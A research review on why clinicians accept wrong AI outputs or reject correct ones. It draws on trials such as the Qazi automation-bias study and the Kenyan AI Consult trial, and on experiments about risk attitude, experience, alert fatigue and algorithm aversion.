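### Perceived risk and acceptance of AI

Clinicians report being more cautious about AI when decisions carry higher risk, according to *Clinicians' Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI in Mental Health* (2026), a scoping review. Kim, Ryan and colleagues (2026) tested this pattern experimentally in *When Do Physicians Trust AI?*, a preprint based on a survey of 420 US family and internal medicine physicians.

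The survey presented a case involving a hypothetical AI tool called MedAssist in three stages. At each stage, the researchers randomly assigned the physician one of two versions and then asked questions about it. In the first stage, the physician faced a decision about either prescribing an antidepressant, which the researchers considered higher risk, or referring the patient for an assessment of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In the second, the physician received either more or less information about the tool. In the third, the tool recommended either for or against acting.

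Neither the type of decision nor the amount of information significantly changed physicians' confidence in their decision or their view of whether the tool improved care. In exploratory analyses, physicians in the prescribing version trusted the tool less to give consistent recommendations, were less convinced that its benefits outweighed its risks, and reported relying more on their own examination. These differences were only about 0.2 points on five-point scales. The two versions also concerned different conditions, so risk may not have caused the differences.

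Physicians who had used AI before, or knew it well, were more confident in their decisions and more likely to think that the tool had improved care. But physicians who already liked AI may have sought out that experience, since the researchers could not assign it at random. Only about 4% of the 10,000 physicians sampled took part, between May 2023 and January 2024. Many more physicians have used AI since then, according to the AMA's surveys.

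The relationship between perceived risk and acceptance can also depend on a clinician's experience. Schulz, Kee and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical experience and perception of risk affect the acceptance and trust*, surveyed 319 gastroenterologists in the Asia-Pacific region about AI that finds, classifies or helps remove growths in the bowel. Those with more than ten years' experience were more accepting of the AI when they expected little risk from it, while less experienced doctors were more accepting when they expected more risk.

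The reversal is hard to interpret. It explained only about 2.5% of the variation in acceptance that remained after accounting for other factors, compared with 28.5% for the doctors' general attitude towards AI. Schulz and colleagues also describe acceptance among junior doctors as low whatever risk they perceived, which does not fit well with a reversal. The reversal might occur because junior doctors who see a procedure as dangerous want any help they can get, but the survey did not test this.

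Perceived risk is different from risk attitude. Schulz and colleagues asked whether doctors expected major risks from the AI system, which measures a belief about the system rather than a doctor's willingness to take risks. A cautious doctor can still believe that the system is safe.

### Stated willingness and observed behaviour

Clinicians who see little risk in a tool don't necessarily follow it. *Factors influencing clinicians' willingness to use an AI-based clinical decision support system* (Choudhury, 2022) surveyed 119 users of a calculator that recommends how much blood to transfuse. Those who thought it riskier were less inclined to use it (standardised coefficient −0.34). On average, users disagreed that the calculator put patients at risk (1.83 out of 5), yet clinicians accepted only about 49% of its recommendations, according to earlier research that Choudhury cites. Some of the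 rejected recommendations may have been wrong for the patient, so the acceptance rate doesn't show how often clinicians should have followed the calculator but didn't.

Observed behaviour can even be the opposite of what a survey suggests. The experienced gastroenterologists in Schulz and colleagues' survey were generally more accepting of AI than their junior colleagues. But *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested examiners on cases of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet, and the experienced examiners were more reluctant to follow AI than the less experienced ones. Examiners disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of all cases.

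*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect among 223 dermatologists, with more experienced dermatologists relying slightly less on the AI system. The dermatologists judged 24 skin lesions, saw an AI answer for each, and could then revise their own. RAIR was only 10% and RSR was 86%, so they rarely switched from a wrong answer to a correct AI one, but also rarely gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI one. They answered on a sliding scale, and small moves towards a correct AI answer often did not count as a correction, so the 10% may understate the AI system's influence.

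Clinicians who dislike AI advice may still rely on it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, but the label didn't change their accuracy or how much they relied on the advice.

### The pull of doing nothing

Acting on an AI output often means doing something extra, such as ordering a test or starting a treatment. Li, Navathe and Zhang (2025) argue in *Aligning incentives* that clinicians are especially likely to distrust AI when it conflicts with their own judgement or with the default of doing nothing. They apply ideas from behavioural economics and report no new data.

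One example is a tool that predicts depression during pregnancy or after birth. If it flags a patient and the clinic has little help to offer, the obstetrician may see the alert mainly as a source of legal risk and hesitate to act. But the alert could also protect the obstetrician from missing a diagnosis. Acting on it takes time that insurers often don't pay for, so an obstetrician who ignores it may simply be short of time.

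A preference for inaction can be described as a higher threshold for acting. If treatment is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 10%, a clinician who gives the harms of treatment three times their proper weight will treat only above 25%. When an AI alert puts the chance at 22%, that clinician will withhold a treatment that would do more good than harm on average. The clinician may fully accept the 22% estimate, even though the decision looks like distrust of the AI.

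With some conditions, however, such as sepsis, patients need treatment and clinicians usually have to decide which one to give. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an AI system listed treatment plans to consider. Clinicians who saw the list chose a plan from it in 38.5% of cases, while clinicians without AI chose one of the same plans in 15.6%. When the advice was poor, the figures were 17.8% with AI and 1.8% without. A list of plans to avoid had little effect, partly because few clinicians would have chosen those plans anyway.

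### Does risk aversion raise or lower reliance on AI?

The most direct evidence that risk-averse clinicians rely less on AI is weak. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), self-described risk-takers were more likely to prefer prediction models whose inputs an algorithm had helped select over models that used only an expert's selection. The study does not identify the participants as clinicians, and preferring a model is not the same as following its advice. *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024) measured risk attitude only as a control variable, and Küper and colleagues did not measure it.

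The assumption is also doubtful because following an AI output can feel safe or dangerous, depending on what the clinician fears and what the output advises.

| What the clinician fears most | AI output advises treatment | AI output advises against treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a disease | Follows it | Rejects it and treats anyway |
| Harming the patient with treatment | Rejects it | Follows it |
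| Trusting an unfamiliar tool | Keeps to own plan | Keeps to own plan |

A clinician who fears missing a disease will seem to trust AI when it flags one and distrust it when it reports none. Caution can also slow a decision without making the clinician more likely to accept or reject the AI's advice. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025) reports two experiments in which participants generally took longer to evaluate advice from AI than advice from a person. According to the researchers' model, they needed more evidence before agreeing or disagreeing with AI.

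An overall measure of reliance can hide these effects. In an invented example, two clinicians see the same 200 AI outputs, of which 100 advise treatment and 100 advise against it. 80 of each kind are correct, and neither clinician can tell which ones are wrong.

| | Clinician who fears missing disease | Clinician who weighs both errors equally |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to treat: followed | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
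| Advice against treatment: followed | 50 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| All outputs followed | 70% | 70% |
| Sick patients left untreated | 18 | 38 |
| Healthy patients treated | 58 | 38 |

The two clinicians each follow 70% of the outputs and make 76 errors, so a study that measured only reliance or accuracy would find no difference between them. But the first leaves 20 fewer sick patients untreated and treats 20 more healthy ones. The first clinician's decisions are better for patients if the disease is deadly and the treatment mild, while the second's are better if the disease is slow and the treatment toxic. To detect an effect of risk attitude, researchers would need to record what each output advised as well as whether the clinician followed it.

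## Why clinicians accept wrong AI outputs

Clinicians sometimes accept a wrong AI output even when they have the knowledge or evidence to reject it. One plausible explanation is that the output directs the clinician's attention and anchors their first hypothesis. Contrary evidence then looks weaker, and the clinician accepts the output because checking it would take time. Experiments directly support only parts of this explanation, because most record the final decision but not how the clinician reached it.

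### From output to decision

Suppose an AI system reads the notes of a breathless patient and suggests pneumonia, but the patient has a blood clot in the lung.

| Step | What the doctor does | Evidence that this happens |
|---|---|---|
| The output directs attention | Listens for signs of pneumonia and asks less about the patient's legs | Partly direct: an AI label changes which evidence doctors collect |
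| It anchors the first hypothesis | Starts from pneumonia instead of a list of possible causes | Mostly inferred from final answers |
| Contrary evidence looks weaker | Puts a swollen calf down to an old injury | Direct, but from an artificial task |
| Checking costs time | Skips the scan that would show the clot | Inferred from models of how people decide whether to check |

In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students missed more dangerous prescriptions when an alert system gave no warning than when they had no alert system. This fits the idea that AI outputs direct attention, but the results don't show where students were looking, or whether they saw the problem and dismissed it.

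A wrong output can also lead a clinician to abandon a correct answer, as happened 23 times in Chanda and colleagues' study. Calling this anchoring makes the stronger claim that a clinician who sees the output first never properly considers the alternatives. The final answer alone can't confirm that, because the clinician might have considered the alternatives and still found the AI's answer more convincing.

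*Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging*, a review, provides some indirect evidence from experiments in which physicians were given suggested diagnoses. Physicians were more likely to accept correct suggestions than to reject incorrect ones, perhaps because a suggestion leads them to favour information that confirms it. The order in which they saw correct and incorrect suggestions did not affect whether they accepted later ones. This counts against the idea that a run of good advice makes physicians careless, at least within a single experiment.

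Large language models (LLMs) may be especially persuasive because they write fluently and confidently. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### Trusting a label over the evidence

The clearest evidence that an AI output can outweigh contrary evidence comes from two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026). The first analysis included 105 doctors, recruited online, with an average of 13 years' experience. The doctors imagined treating a rare disease with a new drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctors decided whether to give the drug, then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

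The labels were wrong, because 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% recovered without it. The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards, they rated how well the drug worked in each group on a scale from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but they gave average ratings of 69.5 for the patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

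The doctors' own decisions made the labels look more accurate than they were. Applying the programmed recovery rates to the average number of patients treated gives roughly these results:

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 30 | 30 |
| Treated | 27 | 17 |
| Recovered | 19 | 14 |

A doctor who only counted recoveries would have concluded that the AI system was right. To discover the mistake, the doctor had to compare only the treated patients, who recovered equally often in both groups. The label also did harm, because about five more patients in the second group would have recovered if doctors had treated them as often as those in the first.

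In the second experiment, with 118 different doctors, the drug had no effect. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they received it, so the number of recoveries no longer appeared to support the labels. The doctors still gave the drug to 78% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, when the correct rating for both was zero.

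Only part of this error came from the AI labels. People often believe a useless treatment works when most patients recover anyway, which could explain why the doctors thought the drug worked even in patients labelled less sensitive. The 20-point gap between the groups is a better measure of the labels' effect.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels could have been reasonable. The doctors knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI system had been validated. In clinical practice, they would have had a medical history, test results and knowledge of similar drugs. Following the labels is easier to defend for the first few patients than for the final ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing 60 outcomes. But to use that evidence well, they would have had to keep a tally or remember the results in four separate categories.

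### Wrong advice for physicians with AI training

Qazi and colleagues tested whether physicians would catch errors in advice from an LLM (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, preprint 2025, published in NEJM AI in 2026). The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and the usual medical resources.

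The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive unaltered recommendations and another 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's registration, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the planned errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says a trained doctor should be able to identify them. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

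| Average score | Unaltered advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Most likely diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

In the preprint, the 14-point difference has a 95% confidence interval of 8.3 to 19.7 points. The adjusted differences are larger than the raw differences in averages because they come from a statistical model.

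These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because three of the second group's six recommendations were unaltered. If both groups did equally well on those three cases, the second group must have averaged about 62% on the other three, 23 points less than the first group. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those physicians, their scores on the altered cases would have been about 33 points lower.

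The reasoning score mostly reflects the final diagnosis. The registration on MedPath gives up to 18 points for the most likely diagnosis but only one for each plausible alternative or correct supporting finding. *Trust or Verify?* (2025), an earlier registration on the AEA RCT Registry, gave the final diagnosis one or two points. The heavier weighting makes sense if a wrong diagnosis is what harms the patient, but it makes the score a weaker measure of how the physicians reasoned.

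Scores also varied more in the group with errors, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points compared with 19.7. This is consistent with some physicians catching an error and others adopting it completely.

The trial therefore gives good evidence of over-reliance, even among physicians who had learned about AI errors and could choose whether to consult the system. It gives weaker evidence of automation bias, because a physician who carefully checked a wrong recommendation and still found it convincing would have lost the same points as one who copied it without checking.

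### Would wrong advice from a person do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would have this effect. The physicians' scores might have fallen just as much if a colleague or a textbook had given them the same wrong recommendations. The trial can't rule this out, because all the physicians had access to AI advice and none received the same advice from a human source.

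| Question | Comparison needed | Did the Qazi trial make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do physicians do worse with wrong AI advice than with correct AI advice? | Wrong and correct AI advice on the same cases | Yes |
| Do they do worse with wrong AI advice than with none? | Wrong AI advice and no AI | No |
| Do they follow AI more readily than people? | The same advice labelled as coming from AI or from a person | No |
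| Does access to AI do more harm than good? | AI with its usual errors and no AI | No |

*Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an older experiment that did vary the label on the advice. Radiologists and physicians in internal and emergency medicine saw chest X-rays with correct or incorrect diagnostic advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a fellow radiologist. Incorrect advice misled physicians regardless of the label, as Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would expect.

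A more recent randomised study points the same way, although so far the evidence is a press report. According to *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026), internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted its recommendations at nearly identical rates whether they thought the advice came from AI or a specialist. Similar adoption rates don't show how well the doctors would have resisted wrong advice from either source.

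The patient-classification experiments also fit the objection. Vinas and colleagues had previously run a version with anonymous internet users, without describing the classification as AI-based, and found the same pattern. But because the participants differed as well as the description, a group of doctors who saw the same labels without any mention of AI would have been a better test.

Some clinicians may favour human advice. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, psychologists and psychotherapists compared psychological advice written by AI with advice written by experts. They could not tell the AI's advice from the experts', but about 94% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. This belief may not have caused their preference, because they guessed the source themselves and may have assumed that the advice they liked better came from an expert. The study also did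 not measure whether they would follow either piece of advice.

The objection holds up well, since none of these comparisons indicates that clinicians follow wrong advice more often because it comes from AI. But the objection concerns why the physicians in the Qazi trial made mistakes, and the advice they received is no less harmful if a colleague could have led them to the same wrong diagnosis.

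Clinicians can still use AI advice differently from human advice. According to the paper on the X-ray experiment, physicians usually review a case themselves before asking a colleague, and then discuss it. An automated system may be harder to question, so a physician may look for reasons to agree with it. This argument applies better to a mark on an image than to a chatbot, which can answer follow-up questions. A physician can ask a chatbot for the evidence against its own diagnosis, although it may defend a wrong answer persuasively.

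### Does access to AI do net harm?

Wrong outputs can harm patients even if access to the AI system helps overall. Whether access helps overall depends on how often the system is wrong and how well physicians do without it. Suppose physicians score 85% with correct advice and 62% with wrong advice, roughly as in the Qazi trial, and would score 75% with no AI. Correct advice then raises their score by 10 points and wrong advice lowers it by 13, so access raises the average score as long as fewer than about 43% of the outputs are wrong. If physicians would score 80% without AI, the limit falls to about 22%.

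Half of the recommendations in the trial's second group contained deliberate errors, an error rate above both limits. The researchers needed many errors to measure the effect of errors with only six cases per physician, but a system that errs that often would be a poor choice for a clinic. The 11.6-point gap between the groups' average scores therefore doesn't predict what would happen with a system that errs less often.

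Trials that compared AI access with no AI access have been more favourable. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarises two randomised studies of GPT-4. In one, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, but in the other, it modestly improved their performance on patient-care tasks. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot, and their accuracy rose. All of the students also reconsidered the case, so the chatbot may not explain all of the improvement.

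Strong and colleagues found that only 10 of 57 studies reporting on trust in clinical AI described over-reliance, confirmation bias or automation bias. Other studies found low trust, dismissed alerts or a sharp loss of trust after the AI system made a mistake. This count can't show how often clinicians follow wrong outputs, because it covers studies rather than decisions and many of the studies were not designed to detect over-reliance.

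### Experience

Experience usually helps clinicians resist wrong outputs, but even experienced clinicians accept some. The best data come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions about how suspicious each one was. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

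| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups did about equally well when the AI's suggestions were correct, so a hospital whose AI system rarely erred might not have noticed a difference in their skill. When the suggestions were wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The study had no group without suggestions, so the drop in accuracy could partly reflect harder mammograms. The error rate was also high, with nearly one in three suggestions wrong after the first ten.

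In the chest X-ray experiment, wrong advice likewise had a stronger effect on internal and emergency physicians than on radiologists, who had more expertise in the task. Radiologists can compare a wrong suggestion with thousands of earlier images. Medical experience may have offered so little protection in the patient-classification experiments because the disease was invented, so nobody had ever treated it. Clinicians may be protected by knowledge that lets them judge the particular output, and years in practice are only a rough guide to whether they have it.

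*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested software that underlines possible signs of autism in a child's medical records and suggests whether the child has autism. Twenty-one clinicians, about half of them still in training, each used real records to decide whether to refer four children for an autism evaluation. They had the software for two of the four children. The researchers deliberately included two cases in which the software's suggestion was wrong.

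| Correct decisions | No AI | Correct AI suggestion | Wrong AI suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still in training | 13 of 20 (65%) | 11 of 16 (69%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Training complete | 15 of 22 (68%) | 9 of 16 (56%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| All clinicians | 28 of 42 (66.7%) | 20 of 32 (62.5%) | 4 of 10 (40.0%) |

The drop from 62.5% to 40.0% was not statistically significant, though it is consistent with over-reliance. Only ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, and two more correct answers would have raised the 40% to 60%. The clinicians also did slightly better without the software than when it gave a correct suggestion, which suggests that chance or differences between the cases had a large effect on the results.

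The difference between trainees and fully trained clinicians was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Leroy and colleagues interpret it as a trade-off in which trainees follow the AI too readily and experienced clinicians sometimes ignore it when it is right. This fits Küper and colleagues' finding that experienced dermatologists relied slightly less on AI in general. But the 0% for trainees comes from four decisions, so the result is better treated as a reason for a larger study than as a measure of how trainees behave.

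### Task difficulty

Difficult cases could increase over-reliance because clinicians have less reason to trust their own answer. But AI systems also make more errors on difficult cases, so researchers who compare how clinicians respond to correct and wrong outputs can mistake an effect of case difficulty for an effect of the output.

In one of the autism cases, the software wrongly suggested that a child, whom the researchers called River, did not have autism. Two of six clinicians made the right decision with the software, and only three of six did without it, although the researchers had accidentally left a sentence in the notes stating that River had autism. The wrong suggestion may have led one more clinician to make the wrong decision, but it doesn't explain most of the mistakes.

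The Qazi trial avoids this problem because both groups diagnosed the same six cases. This makes it stronger evidence that wrong advice causes mistakes, but its published averages don't show whether the effect was larger in harder cases. Lyell and colleagues varied task complexity in their prescribing experiment and found that greater complexity did not make students more susceptible to wrong or missing alerts.

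### Confidence and trust

An AI output can make clinicians more confident without making them more accurate. In the autism study, clinicians rated their confidence in each decision, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 2. The ratings averaged 1.33 with the software and 1.09 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). Confidence was no lower when the software was wrong (1.40) than when it was right (1.31).

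Most of the increase came from trainees, whose average rose from 0.70 without the software to 1.15 with it. The average for fully trained clinicians rose only from 1.45 to 1.50. Trainees may accept wrong outputs partly because they begin unsure and take the suggestion as confirmation. But the difference between the two groups' increases was not significant, and the study did not test whether low confidence caused anyone to follow the software. High confidence could also make experienced clinicians too quick to reject a correct suggestion.

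In the first patient-classification experiment, doctors rated the AI system's reliability 3.65 out of 5 on average. Doctors who considered it more reliable, or who had more positive attitudes to AI in general, were not significantly more influenced by its labels when deciding whom to treat. A sceptical doctor could therefore still follow wrong labels. However, the doctors rated the system after seeing all 60 patients, so the ratings may not reflect how much they trusted it at the start.

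Changing how an AI system presents its outputs might help clinicians question them. Persuasive explanations could make a wrong output more convincing. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a prompt intended to make physicians more careful.

### Time pressure and workload

Time pressure should increase over-reliance because it makes the time spent checking more valuable. In the earlier example of AI-drafted medication lists, a four-minute check prevented harm equivalent to 7.2 minutes of staff time on average. If a clinician is so far behind that each minute is twice as valuable, the check uses the equivalent of eight ordinary minutes and is no longer worthwhile. A clinician can therefore accept more wrong outputs on a busy day without trusting the AI system any more than usual.

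The idea that time pressure makes clinicians accept more wrong AI outputs is a prediction from a model, and there is little direct evidence for it. One trial's registration on MedPath lists time constraints, fatigue during long shifts and financial incentives for efficiency as factors that can worsen automation bias, but the trial did not vary any of them. All the physicians had 75 minutes, or about 12 minutes per case, so the results can't show how the time available affected the number of errors they caught.

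Evidence on whether workload increases over-reliance is also mixed. Leroy and colleagues cite earlier work indicating that over-reliance gets worse in urgent settings where clinicians have a lot to think about. But Lyell and colleagues interrupted students during some of the prescribing tasks and found no effect on automation bias. A brief interruption in a simulation is much less demanding than a night shift with several sick patients, so their result doesn't rule out an effect of heavy workload.

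Lack of time can't be the whole explanation. In the patient-classification experiments, the evidence against the AI labels appeared on the screen after every decision, so the doctors could see it without ordering a test or looking anything up. They still treated patients according to the labels, and by the end they believed that the drug worked better in the patients the AI system had favoured.

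## Why clinicians reject or ignore correct AI outputs

A clinician may never see a correct AI output, see it without reading it, read it and judge it wrong, or agree with it but not act on it. The patient's record looks much the same in all four cases, because it shows only that the clinician did not follow the AI system's advice.

| What happens | Example: a correct sepsis alert | Possible causes |
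|---|---|---|
| The clinician doesn't see the output | A high score appears on a screen that nobody opens | Poor placement, no time to look |
| The clinician sees it but doesn't read it | A nurse closes the alert along with several others | Alert fatigue |
| The clinician reads it and judges it wrong | A doctor attributes the patient's fast pulse to pain | Confidence in a first judgement, distrust after an earlier error |
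| The clinician agrees but doesn't act | A doctor accepts the warning but keeps to the morning's plan | Habit, cost, missing staff or tests |

Solving one of these problems may not solve another. Stronger evidence for an alert won't help a nurse who closes it unread, and a clearer display won't help a clinic that can't run the blood test.

### The Kenyan trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested an LLM-based assistant in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, ran the consultations. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to work with the assistant and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They randomised officers instead of patients because officers would carry what they learned from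 the AI into later consultations.

The assistant, AI Consult, ran on GPT-4o. It analysed what the officer typed into the patient's record and automatically showed a green signal for no issues, yellow for minor issues or red for critical concerns. Officers could accept, change or ignore its advice.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which group the patient was in.

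| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Patients with a fever who received antibiotics | 76% | 79% |
| Patients at risk of diabetes who had a test | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Patients newly diagnosed with hypertension who started treatment | 17% | 24% |

The adjusted odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. This ratio is below 1, which favours the AI group, even though that group's raw failure rate was slightly higher. The two results can point in opposite directions because the clinics contributed unequally to the groups. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the other patients. The adjusted ratio accounts for differences between clinics and between officers. The confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not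 show that the assistant reduced treatment failures.

The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. The panel considered 71.6% of these responses unjustified.

These totals imply a minimum amount of under-reliance. Officers ignored 232 alerts completely, and the panel rated all but 82 alerts safe and appropriate, so officers must have ignored at least 150 safe and appropriate ones. At least 521 of the 805 decisions to follow an alert partly or not at all were unjustified, even if every decision to follow one fully was too.

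The review is less informative about why officers departed from the advice. An officer who followed part of an alert had probably read it, which suggests that many of the problems arose after reading. But the review did not separate officers who disagreed with an alert from those who agreed but could not act on it. Even a safe and appropriate suggestion might not have improved care, because the patient might have been unable to afford the recommended test or the officer might have known something missing from the record.

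### Why better notes did not clearly help patients

The assistant did improve officers' notes. The panel rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and with AI the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. But the software let officers copy parts of the AI's suggestions into their notes, so some of this improvement could reflect the AI's wording rather than a change in care.

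Officers' prescribing changed little. In both groups, they gave antibiotics to about three-quarters of patients with a fever. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that this is perhaps because the habit is deeply ingrained. The trial could also have missed a modest change, because the group had only 315 patients.

Recognising a problem often did not lead to action either. Only about one in 20 patients whom officers identified as at risk of diabetes had a test, and fewer than a quarter of those newly diagnosed with hypertension started treatment. Some of this inaction may have been good care, since a clinician can reasonably wait for a second blood pressure reading. But better recognition can't help patients much if clinicians rarely act on it.

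The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Suppose that following all of the AI's advice would have reduced failures from 20 to 14 per 1,000 patients, but officers acted on only half of the advice that mattered. They would have prevented three failures per 1,000, or about 14 in a group of 4,700. Chance alone would typically shift the difference between two groups of this size by about 13 failures.

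The trial's estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one is possible. The clinics already audited care regularly, which left less room for improvement, although an earlier rollout of a similar tool in the same clinics had reduced errors. Two weeks may also have been too short for some benefits to appear.

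The panel attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the assistant, but the trial could not rule out rare harms. Two of the researchers held stock options in the company that runs the clinics. OpenAI provided computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who have seen many unhelpful alerts may develop alert fatigue, meaning they pay less attention to alerts, and may close a correct one without reading it. Strong and colleagues found reports that frequent false alarms and software that fitted poorly into clinicians' work made outputs more burdensome to review and disrupted the task.

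Unhelpful alerts can build up quickly. In the sepsis study by Wong and colleagues, staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 high scores for each case of sepsis that appeared within 12 hours. If each response takes five minutes, that is about two to three hours of work per case. A nurse experiences this mainly as a series of false alarms, even though the time may be well spent if it saves a life. If 4% of alerts are followed by sepsis within 12 hours, a nurse who responds to 20 alerts has a 44% chance of seeing no cases.

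Nurses can reasonably ignore sepsis alerts that have often been wrong, but doing so can still harm the next patient with sepsis. They learn from experience how often the alerts are wrong, but not how much a correct alert helps a patient.

More than nine in ten red alerts in Kenya were sound, so false alarms among them can't explain much of the under-reliance there. But AI Consult monitored every visit and also gave yellow signals for minor issues. Officers who grew tired of the yellow signals may have paid less attention to the red alerts. The panel reviewed only red alerts, so its results can't confirm this.

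### Holding on to a first judgement

Clinicians can anchor on their own first judgement as well as on an AI output. A doctor who has decided that a patient has a migraine may dismiss an AI warning of a brain haemorrhage as a mistake instead of reconsidering. Anchoring may help explain why the dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' experiment, who gave their own answer first, rarely switched to a correct AI answer.

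The Kenyan officers may have faced a similar problem. The assistant commented on what they had already typed, so by the time a red alert appeared, an officer might have settled on a diagnosis and told the patient. Changing the plan then would take more effort than following the same advice from the start. The trial did not vary when the advice appeared, so it can't show how much the timing mattered.

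*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), an influential older experiment, also found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. The experiment varied whether radiologists saw the predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved their diagnoses, but on average the AI predictions did not. The radiologists also double-counted evidence that both they and the AI had used. The researchers concluded that, unless such mistakes could be corrected, it would usually be better to give a case to either a radiologist or the AI than to both.

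Later evidence is more favourable to combining clinicians and AI. In the 2026 review by Strong and colleagues, 76 of 87 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI reported positive results, although many took place in controlled settings. The Hindustan Times opinion article *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* cites an analysis of 52 studies in which access to AI improved clinicians' performance by seven percentage points. In most cases, however, either the clinicians or the AI system did at least as well alone as the two did together. AI often helps clinicians, but they still seem to miss part of the benefit, as the radiologists did.

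### Losing trust after a visible error

Algorithm aversion can lead clinicians to reject an AI system's correct outputs after they see it make a mistake. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject found algorithm aversion, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. People may override an algorithm even when they have heard it is more accurate than they are.

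A single mistake should usually reduce trust only slightly. If a system has been right in 45 of 50 cases and then makes another error, its accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. But it can be reasonable to lose more trust if the mistake reveals a fault that will recur. For example, a clinician who discovers that a prescribing tool does not read the allergy list has good reason to doubt all its prescriptions, including those that turn out to be safe.

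Clinicians can also lose trust when they see a mistake in the AI's reasoning about the current patient. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three US physicians evaluated AI answers to 315 cases from medical examinations, textbooks and similar sources. They rejected the main system's reasoning in 50 cases, most often because it was circular (21 cases) or misused evidence the system had found (15). In 49 of those 50 cases, they also ranked another system's final answer above the main system's.

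The bad reasoning may not have caused the low rankings, since the same medical mistake could have made the physicians dislike both the reasoning and the answer. Even so, showing the reasoning can lead physicians to reject a correct answer. A physician who notices that the reasoning misstates a guideline may discard the answer without checking whether other evidence supports it.

### Trust in agentic and non-agentic AI

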